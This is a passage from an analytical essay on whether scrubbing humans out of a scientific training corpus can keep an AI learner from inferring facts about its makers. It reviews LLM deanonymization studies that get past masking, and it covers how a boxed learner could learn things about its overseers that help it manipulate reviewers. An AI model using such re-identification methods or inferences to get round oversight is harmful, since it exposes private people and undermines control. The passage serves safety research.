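Finding the paper doesn't always identify the speaker, because a paper may have several authors, though some of the six publications were theses, which have only one. None of the scientists confirmed a match, so the result depends on Li's judgement that the methods, findings, timelines and teams matched too closely to be a coincidence. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

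Li's explanation is that the research projects acted as quasi-identifiers, because few people work on the same niche problem with the same method. This makes a scientific corpus hard to scrub, because a scrubber can delete a scientist's name and university but has to keep the problem and the method.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the scientists in the same interviews. Their system named 11 of 33, and they judged nine of the names correct, though they too could not be certain. To get answers they could check, they turned to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and found 338 users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, account handles and links, and gave the result to an *agent*, a language model that can carry out a series of steps,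 such as web searches.

The agent named 226 of the 338 targets correctly and 25 incorrectly. It declined to answer for nearly all the others. Its *recall*, the share of targets it found, was 67 per cent, and its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 per cent.

The anonymity in this test was artificial, because the accounts belonged to people who had linked them to their real names. Such people probably write more freely about their jobs than people who are hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say that their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. More reasoning effort improved the results in other experiments, which suggests that the models didn't rely on memory alone, though it may still have helped.

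A separate experiment measured how much language models add to older methods. It tried to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An adaptation of the Netflix attack, which reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent of the matching accounts at 99 per cent precision. The method built on language models found 45.1 per cent. A similarity search alone found 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having a model read and compare a shortlist of candidates.

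Part of this gap probably reflects how much the checklist left out. When Lermen and colleagues matched users across Reddit film forums, both methods started with the same list of films and inferred ratings, and the new method raised recall at 99 per cent precision only from zero to 2.8 per cent. But those users had revealed little, and nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. Among users with at least ten films in common, the new method matched 48 per cent at 90 per cent precision.

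Every LinkedIn profile in the main experiment also had a matching account, which a real attacker couldn't count on. Suppose an attacker searches for 10,000 people, of whom only 100 have an account. With 45 per cent recall, he finds 45 of them. If he also names a wrong account for 1 per cent of the other 9,900, he makes 99 false identifications, so most of his answers are wrong. He can require stronger evidence before naming an account, but then he finds fewer people. In a test on Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision.

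### Interviews with known answers

Because it was uncertain who had given the Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li (2026) built a test with known answers in *AGENTDOXX*. They chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities and collected facts about them from public web pages. A language model then wrote an imaginary interview with each person about AI at work, hinting at employers and publications without naming them. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

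Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The best five identified between 47 and 48 per cent of the people. Web search helped all four models that they tested both with and without it. Without search, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15 to 28 per cent, and an older model identified 2.8 per cent. The three had evidently learned enough about these people in training to recognise them from a description. These results leave open how a model without such outside knowledge would do.

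The models that could search struggled mainly to find the right page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the model gave the correct answer 91 per cent of the time, but even the most successful searcher found the name for only 53 per cent of the interviews. Professors were the easiest to identify. On average, a model confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, field and publications are easy to find online and together fit one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

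People who invite questions from strangers on Reddit are more visible than most, so these rates don't apply to the general public. When Wen and Li tested all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that held up over repeated runs. They used a different procedure and had no confirmed identities to check against, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

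### What masking misses

Wen and Li then masked names, places and other entities in 143 of their interviews and reran 12 of the configurations on them. At least one still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of cases. The sample included only interviews that at least one attacker had solved before the masking, so this rate doesn't apply to the full set. There, the attackers had together solved 506 of 822 interviews. If masking worked about as well on all 506, roughly half of the full set would still be identifiable.

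Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3 per cent on the masked interviews. If the combined figure is right, the other eleven attackers solved nothing that Kimi K3 missed. That is possible but odd, so the combined figure may be too low. The attackers' average success rate fell from 75 per cent to 62 per cent.

Masking tools look for certain kinds of words, but the evidence of who wrote a text often lies in a combination of ordinary ones. Somebody might write, "I gave up nursing to open a bakery on the island, and our twins started school that week," which contains no name or address to mask. Suppose one adult in 100 has worked as a nurse, one in 2,000 owns a bakery, one in 50 lives on a small island and one in 100 has twins. If these facts are independent, only one adult in a billion fits all four. That is about 30 bits of information, more than the 28 needed to single out one American, yet a filter that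 checks each phrase separately would let all four through.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better than masking and cut attackers' average success rate to 34 per cent. But some models still gave the right name after flagging that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and attributing them to transcription errors.

Wen and Li also instructed the models not to identify anyone. The average success rate fell to 22 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Asking a scrubbed learner questions may therefore not reveal everything it has found.

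### Recognising the authors of papers

Scientific papers are closer to a scrubbed corpus than interviews are, and many journals and conferences already remove authors' names before review. Reviewers seem to be poor at guessing who the authors are. For *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess, and 74 to 90 per cent of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

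A model trained on researchers' other papers can often identify who wrote an anonymized one. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, selected 2,070 authors with about a hundred papers each from a public archive of preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. They trained a neural network on four-fifths of the papers and tested it on the rest, with the authors' names removed. The network used each paper's text and the number of times each surname appeared in its references. Its guess matched one of the paper's authors for 73.4 per cent of the test papers, while random guessing would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts.

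Citations are an obvious clue to authorship, since people cite themselves, but the network was almost as accurate without them. It reached 70.0 per cent accuracy with the text alone. With the references alone it reached 54.3 per cent, or 43.3 per cent once Bauersfeld and colleagues had removed the self-citations. Deleting every bibliography would therefore remove little of the evidence of authorship.

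Adding more candidates didn't make authors much harder to identify either. With 25 papers per author, accuracy was 57.0 per cent for 2,070 authors and 56.4 per cent for 5,292. But all the candidates were prolific, and the network had learned their habits from papers with names attached. It probably relied heavily on topic, because a new paper on one kind of crystal is likely to be by a physicist who has already written forty on it. Bauersfeld and colleagues also discarded images and equations, so they tested only scientific prose, and their result doesn't show how much a bare derivation reveals.

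General-purpose language models can sometimes identify a paper's author without special training. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed two models only the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training data ended. Each model had to pick the last author from five names, and the other four were researchers in the same area. The better model was right 42 per cent of the time. It was right 69 per cent of the time when the other four came from unrelated fields, so the research topic provides much of the signal. Authors were easier to identify from medical abstracts than from computer science abstracts.

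Gloire and Mitra emphasise that 20 graduate researchers scored only 11 per cent on the same task. I put less weight on this, because picking a name at random would score 20 per cent. Something misled the human judges, perhaps a tendency to choose the more familiar names. It is fairer to compare the model with chance, and it did about twice as well. Gloire and Mitra acknowledge that senior researchers might do better, and that they tested only two models and always offered five names. In an early trial they let the models name authors freely, but the answers were too inconsistent to analyse.

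### Rewriting text against a simulated attacker

Language models that can find the clues masking misses can also help remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) alternate between two models. One tries to infer the writer's personal attributes and explains which clues it used, and the other makes those passages vaguer. The first model then repeats its inference on the new version, and the cycle continues for several rounds.

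They tested this on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 in both roles and as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3 per cent after commercial masking and 41.6 per cent after five rounds of rewriting. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges rated the rewritten text 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for the masked text, though they rated only versions from the first three rounds.

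Broad facts were much easier to infer than narrow ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the writer's city in 1.3 per cent of cases but the country in 46 per cent. Some of the correct countries were probably lucky guesses, since a few countries supply most of Reddit's English-speaking users. But many small details of spelling, prices, schools and sports also point to a country, and an editor has to catch nearly all of them. This is discouraging for scrubbing scientific data, which has to hide facts much broader than a country.

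The method also depends on the quality of the simulated attacker. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, ran it with small models on local machines to avoid sending private text to an AI company. The small models flagged leaks that weren't there, and the rewriter kept cutting until a lively story had become a bland summary. Duan and colleagues added a third model that checks whether each supposed leak is real before the rewriter edits the text, and report that this preserved much more of the meaning.

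GPT-4 had no web access in the 2024 tests. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested defences against agents that search the web, using 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Their method, AURA, first has a model with web search look for details that could identify the speaker. It then blanks out the risky passages, writes several sets of replacements, and keeps the version that leaks least. To measure how useful the text remained, they paired facts about each speaker with facts about what that speaker said, and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs could still be recovered.

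In this table, each range covers three different attackers, and for AURA the ranges also cover three underlying models.

| Defence | Speakers re-identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other entities | 26–40 | 96% |
| One simple request to a model to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting, as in Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
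| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

The word replacement in the last two rows uses differential privacy, which provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At its strictest setting, it protected everyone but left no useful text.

AURA's advantage over repeated rewriting came mainly from searching for details specific to each speaker. When Li and colleagues limited AURA to the eight standard attributes, such as age and location, attackers re-identified between 3 and 14 people. So the defence works much better when the editor knows what an attacker could look up, and the editor of a large corpus would need to know this for every document. Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and warn that stronger attackers may find clues that the three in their test missed. The speakers also never confirmed their identities,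 so "re-identified" in the table means that an attacker's answer matched the identity the researchers had settled on.

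## Does this record apply to an AI that has seen only the scrubbed corpus?

The roles seem to match well. The scrubbed document corresponds to the released record, the deleted reference to people corresponds to the deleted name, and the learner corresponds to the attacker. In both cases, somebody removes the obvious identifiers, keeps the useful data, and hopes that it doesn't reveal what was removed. Netflix's contestants needed the same ratings that exposed its subscribers, and a scientific corpus contains far more detail than a list of films.

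The attackers were people, or models that had read a great deal of human writing. They already knew what a governor was and what they were looking for, and they could usually tell when they had found it. A learner that has seen only the scrubbed corpus starts with none of this knowledge, so we can't use the success rates of those attacks to predict how well it would do. Its task is harder than Sweeney's in some ways and much easier in others.

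### Working without the voter list

Without the Cambridge voter list, Sweeney could have learned a good deal about illness in Massachusetts, but she would have needed another source to identify any of the patients. GPT-4 likewise needed outside knowledge to place the hook-turn commuter in Melbourne. An AI that sees only the scrubbed corpus has no such outside source while it trains.

The AI still has the rest of the corpus, and one document can serve as auxiliary information for another. Suppose a table in one paper gives the tolerable intake of a solvent as 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per day, and a table in another gives it as 7 milligrams per day. Neither table contains a body mass for a filter to delete, but dividing the second figure by the first gives 70 kilograms, the mass of the organism the limits apply to. The attack on the US census also combined tables that looked harmless on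 their own. An editor who reads one document at a time can't catch this, and checking every pair is impractical because ten million documents form about 50 trillion pairs.

The science in the corpus also helps. A learner that knows the temperatures at which water freezes and proteins fall apart can draw inferences from the fact that so many experiments ran at about 20°C. Sweeney had to buy her auxiliary information, but the developers deliberately give the learner this scientific knowledge because it needs it for tasks such as designing a battery.

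### A target that needs no singling out

The learner doesn't need the 28 bits that single out one American, because the facts that matter for scrubbing are mostly true of nearly everyone. Hiding a person in a crowd therefore doesn't protect those facts. The men in the invented hospital table share a diagnosis, which is exactly what someone trying to learn about them as a group wants to know.

Adding noise to protect individuals also does little to hide averages. If a publisher adds a random error of about 50 kilograms to each of 10,000 body masses, the individual entries become unreliable, but the errors largely cancel in the average, which is still accurate to about half a kilogram.

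A broad fact can also need little evidence. Living things range from bacteria of about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms to whales of about 10⁵ kilograms, a span of 20 powers of ten, or about 66 doublings. A learner that considers each doubling equally likely needs only log₂ 66, or about six, bits of information to place its makers' mass within a factor of two. This is less than half the information in a full birth date.

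Facts that would help an AI manipulate people can also be about a group, such as reviewers' tendency to skip the appendix. To learn them, the AI has to find evidence about how people judge and choose, which is probably scarcer in a physics paper than evidence about how much people weigh.

### How weak evidence adds up

A thousandth of a bit of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 2^0.001, or about 1.0007. If a habit of presentation appears in 51.9 per cent of papers when their authors have limited memories and in 50 per cent when they don't, checking one paper for it yields about that much evidence on average. No editor would notice a difference of 1.9 percentage points.

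If ten million documents each yield a thousandth of a bit, and their evidence is independent, the total is 10,000 bits. That would be enough to bring initial odds of one to 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits, up to even. About ten bits could be enough to make a learner seriously suspect that it has makers. To keep the total below that, the scrubbers would have to keep the average leak below a millionth of a bit per document. The same kind of addition made it possible to identify people who had contributed to pooled DNA.

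However, documents are not independent. The second paper in base ten adds almost no evidence to the first, because a learner can predict its use of base ten from the first. If the evidence in every pair of documents has correlation ρ, then *n* documents provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.01, ten million documents provide as much evidence as about 100 independent ones, and the 10,000 bits shrink to a tenth of a bit.

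This is probably too harsh, since two papers from one laboratory share many habits, but a paper on optics and one on enzymes may share few. Still, a thousandth of a bit per document could add up to 10,000 bits or to practically nothing, so I would not rely on the larger figure. The number of different traces matters more than the number of documents. Base ten is evidence about fingers and the solvent tables are evidence about mass, so neither makes the other redundant.

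The learner also has to consider the possibility that the data had makers. Evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses the learner has already formed, so it can't raise the learner's confidence in a hypothesis the learner has never considered.

Training rewards better predictions, not true explanations as such. The right hypothesis would improve the learner's predictions of the whole corpus by the same 10,000 bits in total. If a typical document takes 10,000 bits to predict, the whole corpus takes 100 billion, and knowing about the makers would reduce that by one ten-millionth. The learner would probably learn a great deal of chemistry before so small an improvement made any difference.

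Even then, the learner could get most of the saving from the habits alone. It could learn, for example, that measurements often end in a zero or a five without learning why. The explanation is worth learning only if one idea about the makers accounts for many such habits and takes up less space than a list of them. That seems quite possible, because a short description of an animal with ten fingers and a poor memory would account for a lot of habits. A model that can reason at length might also work out the explanation while solving a problem, even if it wasn't useful in training.

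### Structure and reference

Suppose the learner concludes that some of its data concerns a population of beings with two sexes and a mass of about 70 kilograms. It still hasn't connected that description to anything real. For all it knows, the population could be a textbook device, like a frictionless plane. Sweeney was in much the same position before she bought the voter list, when she had a detailed description of a patient but did not know who the patient was.

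This gap probably protects humanity less well than it protects a hospital patient. Identifying the patient requires information from outside the file, but the learner already has something its makers produced, the corpus itself. If it considers where the corpus came from, the 70-kilogram beings are the obvious candidates. It could therefore come to believe that its makers are real without any outside information, although it would have no way to check.

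Particular facts are harder to infer. Even a learner that was sure its makers existed would not know where their planet is, what they call themselves, or whether a question came from one of them or from another machine.

### How far can intelligence stretch scarce data?

All this depends partly on how intelligent the learner is. The best-known argument that a very intelligent reader needs very little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees stars across the galaxy brighten and dim one at a time, about once a second. The flickers turn out to be a message of 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which people study for ten years before the next one arrives. They work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and after a few more pictures they understand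 its physics. Over millennia they also learn enough about the senders, who are not very intelligent, to trick them into giving humanity access to their internet.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He grants that a bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and that a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed version. But he thinks these limits lie far above anything humans have achieved. His standard of efficiency is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and that no real computer could carry out.

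A computational physicist who writes as titotal responded in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal accepts that the first few frames of video rule out a great many possible worlds, but argues that later frames soon add much less. Once twenty frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first adds very little. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more of interest than a cheap one.

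The frames also lack the evidence needed to decide between theories. Under Newton's law, two apples attract each other, but 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. (titotal's own figure for the distance is more than ten times smaller because of an error that doesn't affect the argument.) A webcam would show two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction between them. The same footage would fit a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls on everything above it, just as well. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a draught-proof cage to measure the attraction between objects in a room. The essay opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and titotal later reveals that both are computer graphics,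 made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Some readers of the essay defended Yudkowsky, arguing that general relativity may look about as simple as Newton's law to a mind that finds curved geometry easy. The basic laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, they said, and a photograph holds megabytes. Others replied that a reasoner also has to specify how those laws give rise to these particular pixels, which involves a planet, apples and a camera, and takes far more information than the laws themselves. Another reader observed that the picture's existence is also evidence, because most conceivable laws of physics would never produce anyone to take it.

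I think titotal is right about the apple. Nothing in three frames favours general relativity over its simpler rivals, and having a theory "under consideration" is too weak a standard to help the AI much. The story is also a poor model of scrubbing, because its message isn't scrubbed. The pictures show the aliens themselves, moving objects with their tentacles and trying to teach the viewers a word for "rock". People work out the aliens' psychology by watching them for millennia.

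An AI trained on the scrubbed corpus would be far better off than an AI with three frames. Ten million papers of 30 kilobytes each contain more than half a million times as much data as the first alien message. The papers also meet titotal's main requirement, that observations be fit for purpose, because scientists designed the experiments to isolate one variable at a time. But they designed them to study things like superconductors and enzymes, not the experimenters. On titotal's principles, the AI should therefore gain a thorough knowledge of physics but only a patchy knowledge of humans.

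One of the essay's readers suggested astronomy as a guide to which facts an AI could infer from a scrubbed corpus. Astronomers can tell what a distant star is made of and detect its planets from a slight, periodic dimming of its light. They can't locate the islands on those planets or tell what any inhabitants find beautiful. titotal pointed out that even the successful inferences depend on centuries of experiments on Earth, but a scrubbed corpus would contain the results of those experiments. If the comparison holds, the AI could infer its makers' size and surroundings, but it would have much more difficulty inferring their tastes, which matter most for manipulation.

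### The case of the seed numbers

In October 2026 an AI model extracted specific facts about people from a few strings of digits. Much of the internet relies on digital signatures that use *elliptic curves*, a type of equation, and a US standard from 2000 lists which curves to use. Each of the main curves comes from a 160-bit "seed". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, which led some people to suspect a trick. The best available explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had produced them by scrambling a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

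An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee didn't mention the joke sentence and that the model needed less than half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) relays Anthropic's description of the method. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random-number generator common in the 1990s. It then found that in some of the seeds every block of 32 bits began with a zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times. One standard generator produces exactly this pattern. Such generators can be run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude ran this one back to its starting numbers, which turned out to be clock readings.

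The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the answer by writing his own version of the program. The seed of the curve P-256 is the 1,842nd candidate from a generator that somebody started with the number 871,696,354. Computers commonly count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and counting that many seconds gives 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997. Valsorda calculates that choosing a moment in 1997–98 and a usable candidate allows barely 30 bits of freedom. A random 160-bit seed would match one of those choices about once in 2^130 attempts, so the match is not a coincidence.

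A scrubber would keep seeds like these because they look like noise, mention nobody, and are needed by mathematicians to check how the curves were generated. Yet they revealed the second at which a person started a program and which software that person used.

Claude, however, already knew a lot about human software, including which generators programmers used in the 1990s and that computers count seconds from 1970. A scrubbed learner with enough number theory might still discover that a simple recurrence produces the seeds. It would then have six starting numbers, all between 863 million and 892 million, but no reason to think they had anything to do with time.

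Even Claude's solution has a gap. Valsorda found that the generator yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standards used, and neither he nor Anthropic can explain why the program skipped the rest. He suspects the program may have had a bug. The generator was therefore easier to reconstruct than the decisions or mistakes of the people who ran it.

### Information that arrives in use

The first user might supply the missing reference. Suppose a chemist gives the learner a file of radiation counts from a sample of fluorine-18, with the computer's time stamps still in it. The learner knows from its physics that fluorine-18 loses half its activity in about 6,600 seconds. If the counts halve each time the stamp rises by 6,600, the stamps are in seconds. A file from late 2026 would have stamps near 1.796 billion. A learner that had already recovered the starting numbers could now guess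 that they are times too, and that somebody was running programs about 29 years before the measurement.

Ordinary requests are also evidence about whoever makes them. One example is a request for a battery that weighs less than 200 grams, works between −20°C and 45°C and does no harm if swallowed. Another is a request to avoid cobalt when no law of physics forbids using it.

Reactions to the learner's answers are more worrying because they directly reflect how people judge. Each accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, but a thousand verdicts can carry up to a thousand bits about the reviewers, whom the learner isn't supposed to understand. Comments on its reasoning can carry far more, a drawback Shah acknowledged when he argued for that kind of oversight.

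A web search tool would undo the scrubbing almost at once. One encyclopedia page on human beings would be enough for the learner to match a structure it had inferred in training, much as Sweeney matched a hospital file to the voter list she had bought. Less obvious tools also leak information, such as a programming environment, which comes with error messages in English, a calendar and the names of the people who wrote it.

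Developers can limit some of this. They can pose only formal problems that mention no people, as Kumar and Garrabrant proposed, and withhold any tool that reaches outside. If they also freeze the model after training and clear its memory after every session, it can't combine evidence from different users, and it has only one conversation in which to connect what it has inferred to the person asking. But developers usually want to improve a model by training it further on people's verdicts. Those verdicts then become training data, and developers can't scrub them without removing the judgements they want the model to learn from.

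## What about humans remains in a scientific corpus after scrubbing?

Real filters miss some direct references to humans, but even a perfect filter would leave indirect traces in the corpus. A learner could draw much firmer conclusions from some of these traces than from others.

### Words

Even dry papers often use "we", and many textbooks use "you". These words make sense only if several speakers address one another, so a learner could infer fairly confidently that its corpus had authors. Developers could rewrite the pronouns, but commands ("heat the mixture") and questions also imply that someone is being addressed.

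Metaphors carry more information about the authors' bodies. Scientists *see* that a result follows, *grasp* an argument and introduce a contrast with *on the other hand*. A learner that knew only equations might treat these words as arbitrary labels. If its corpus also covered animals, it could connect seeing with eyes and grasping with hands, and guess that the authors have both. No study seems to have measured how much a model could learn this way.

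Developers could try to remove all natural language from the corpus. In *The nature of properly human mathematics*, Ruelle (2023) observes that mathematicians can in principle translate their proofs into formal language, but that people can hardly understand the result. This would make it harder for operators to check the learner's work, and laboratory chemistry has no equivalent formal language.

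### Numbers and units

Mathematics gives no reason to count in tens. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) proves that place notation shortens large numbers exponentially in any base from two upwards. So the learner has to look elsewhere to explain why its corpus uses base ten, and would probably find the reason only if the corpus described the anatomy of five-fingered animals.

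Units also preserve history. Agnoli and D'Agostini's *Why does the meter beat the second?* recounts that the second was originally 1/86,400 of a day and the metre a ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. The modern definitions don't mention the Earth, so a filter would keep them. A second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium, and a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Nobody starting afresh would choose those numbers, so the learner could be nearly certain that they preserve older units. If it also encountered hours and minutes, it could guess that the second began as a fraction of a day, because many organisms have daily rhythms of about 24 hours.

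Agnoli and D'Agostini also noticed that a pendulum one metre long takes almost exactly one second per swing. The time is π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, which gives about 1.003 seconds when *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Physics doesn't explain the match. Until the spring of 1791, most scientists wanted to define the unit of length by a pendulum that takes one second per swing, and Agnoli and D'Agostini suspect that the French Academy chose its fraction of the meridian to come close to that length. A learner could form the same suspicion from the metre, the second and *g*, but it could hardly be more certain than Agnoli and D'Agostini, who also have the historical records.

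The value of *g* also gives a rough estimate of the planet's size. Surface gravity is (4/3)π*G*ρ*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, ρ the planet's average density and *R* its radius. A planet of rock and metal has a density of perhaps 3,000 to 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives a radius between 4,400 and 11,700 kilometres, a range that includes the actual radius of 6,370 kilometres.

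Standard pressure, 101,325 pascals, is another number that doesn't follow from the laws of physics. Divided by *g*, it gives about 10,300 kilograms of air above each square metre of ground. Many experiments run at 20 to 25 °C without heating or cooling, so the learner could conclude that water is liquid where its makers live.

A learner could also work out what humans breathe. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) describes a program that extracted tens of thousands of recipes for inorganic materials from published papers. To balance the chemical equations, the program often had to add gases from the air, such as oxygen. A learner doing the same arithmetic would find that some products contain more oxygen than their listed ingredients could have supplied. These conclusions about the planet are among the firmest in the catalogue,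 because many unrelated experiments support them.

Physical constants alone support much looser conclusions. *The Height of a Giraffe* (Page, 2007) assumes only that some animals consist of complicated molecules and breathe an atmosphere that has lost its hydrogen and helium. The molecules must hold together, which limits the temperature, and the planet's gravity must be weak enough for the light gases to escape but strong enough to keep the heavier ones. From these constraints, Page derives a planet with 1.4 times the Earth's radius and 0.69 times its surface gravity. The tallest animal that could run there without overheating would be about 3.6 metres tall.

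That is close to a giraffe's height, but Page knew the answer when he chose the argument. An earlier version by the physicist William Press, based on the largest animal that could fall over without breaking, gave 2.6 centimetres. A third argument, by Brandon Carter, gave about 3,200 metres. Page's own method also makes the planet's surface 25 times too hot, an error that largely cancels out later. A learner that tried this could not know which argument to trust.

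### What scientists choose to study

A corpus that covers thousands of diseases indirectly describes the body that gets them. If it has far more papers on rice, wheat and maize than on other grasses, those three are probably food crops. *Chemical Property Prediction Under Experimental Biases* (2020) cites toxicity, side effects, cost and research trends among the factors that influence which compounds chemists choose. The selection of compounds in a corpus therefore partly reflects human concerns.

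Visible light is a weaker clue. Scientists report the colours of their samples and make many measurements between 400 and 700 nanometres, a tiny part of the spectrum. A learner might infer that the scientists' eyes work in that range, and that they evolved under a star with a surface at 5,000 to 6,000 degrees, because such a star shines most brightly in that range. However, many molecules also absorb light in that range, so even scientists without eyes would have a good reason to measure there.

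Chemists' habits show up in their data even where they have no practical purpose. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) examined 5,010 crystal structures that chemists had made using amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. The structures contained 415 amines, but 70 of them appeared in 79 per cent of the structures. To check whether the popular amines worked better, they ran 548 experiments on 55 amines, choosing the quantities and acidity at random. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines and from 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. Cost and availability didn't explain the preference either.

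Jia and colleagues conclude that some amines are popular for human reasons, probably familiarity and copying, though they could not identify the psychological process. Chemists might favour symmetrical molecules, for example, because they like them or because they remember them more easily, and the data would look the same either way. A learner that could predict which amines work would find that popularity depends on something else. That would reveal something about how people choose, which is the most damaging grade of leak, although the learner would still be far from predicting what a reviewer will overlook.

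The same pattern appears elsewhere in chemistry. In the dataset behind *Revealing the Relationship Between Publication Bias and Chemical Reactivity with Contrastive Learning* (2024), 500 compounds of one type, the aryl halides, account for more than half of the reactions. Sun and David found that models trained on the extracted recipes captured how chemists think about synthesizing materials but offered little new guidance on making them.

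Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a molecule's structure reveals who made it. They linked drug-like molecules in a public database to the researchers who reported them, and trained a classifier to choose among 1,815 prolific authors from structure alone. Its first guess was right 27 per cent of the time, and its top five guesses included a correct author 60 per cent of the time. A baseline that used only how often each author appeared had a top-five accuracy of 0.15 per cent. The test molecules had different core structures from those in training, so the classifier wasn't just recognising near-copies.

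A second model then predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein, using only the protein's name and the classifier's guesses about the molecule's author. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652, almost the same as the 0.656 of a model given the molecule's structure. Blevins and Quigley take this to mean that a model can do well by learning which laboratories pursue which targets. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also found that the author guesses preserve a lot of information about the structure, so the second model may have learned some chemistry indirectly. A scrubbed learner would have no author names to train on. It could still sort molecules into families by style, and might tentatively infer that different makers produced them.

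### Instruments, exercises and proofs

Chemists usually weigh out grams, pour millilitres and grind powders in a mortar. The reactions would often work as well at much smaller or larger scales, so these quantities suggest experimenters of a size to handle a flask comfortably. The inference is loose, since cost and safety also favour small batches. In particle physics, a learner that worked out how large a machine must be to reach the highest reported energies could infer that its builders cooperated in great numbers. The learner could also put undated papers roughly in order, because measurements of the same constant tend to become more precise over time.

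Textbooks contain more evidence about minds. Their problems are usually ordered by how hard they are for people, which differs from how hard they are for a computer. Worked solutions also leave out steps. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a language model that Meta trained on scientific text, points out that people write down the main steps and do the rest in their heads. Filling in the missing steps would give a learner an estimate of how much its makers can work out without paper. Ruelle puts human working memory at about seven objects.

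Ruelle thinks humans' small working memory shaped mathematics itself, because it makes us need short names for complicated things. *Mathematical platonism reconsidered* (Ruelle, 2000) argues that human mathematics bears "strong marks" of the brain's structure and shortcomings, and *Conversations on mathematics with a visitor from outer space* (Ruelle, 1998) considers which of its features such a visitor might find peculiar. But Ruelle used known facts about the brain to explain the mathematics. An AI trained on scrubbed data would have to infer facts about the brain from the mathematics, which is harder because other kinds of mind might produce similar mathematics.

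Aksenov and colleagues measured one of these features in MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of computer-checked definitions and theorems, each building on earlier ones. Replacing every term in the longest entry with its definition until only basic symbols remained would produce about 10^104 symbols. Yet the entries as people write them stay about the same length, however many layers of definitions lie beneath them. Aksenov and colleagues attribute this partly to our limited capacity to remember new concepts.

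*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than us would have to keep to mathematics that definitions can compress, because they couldn't handle proofs of 10^100 steps either. Compressible mathematics therefore shows only that its makers are finite, which the learner could have assumed. The typical length of an entry may reveal more about human memory, though it could also reflect the library's house style.

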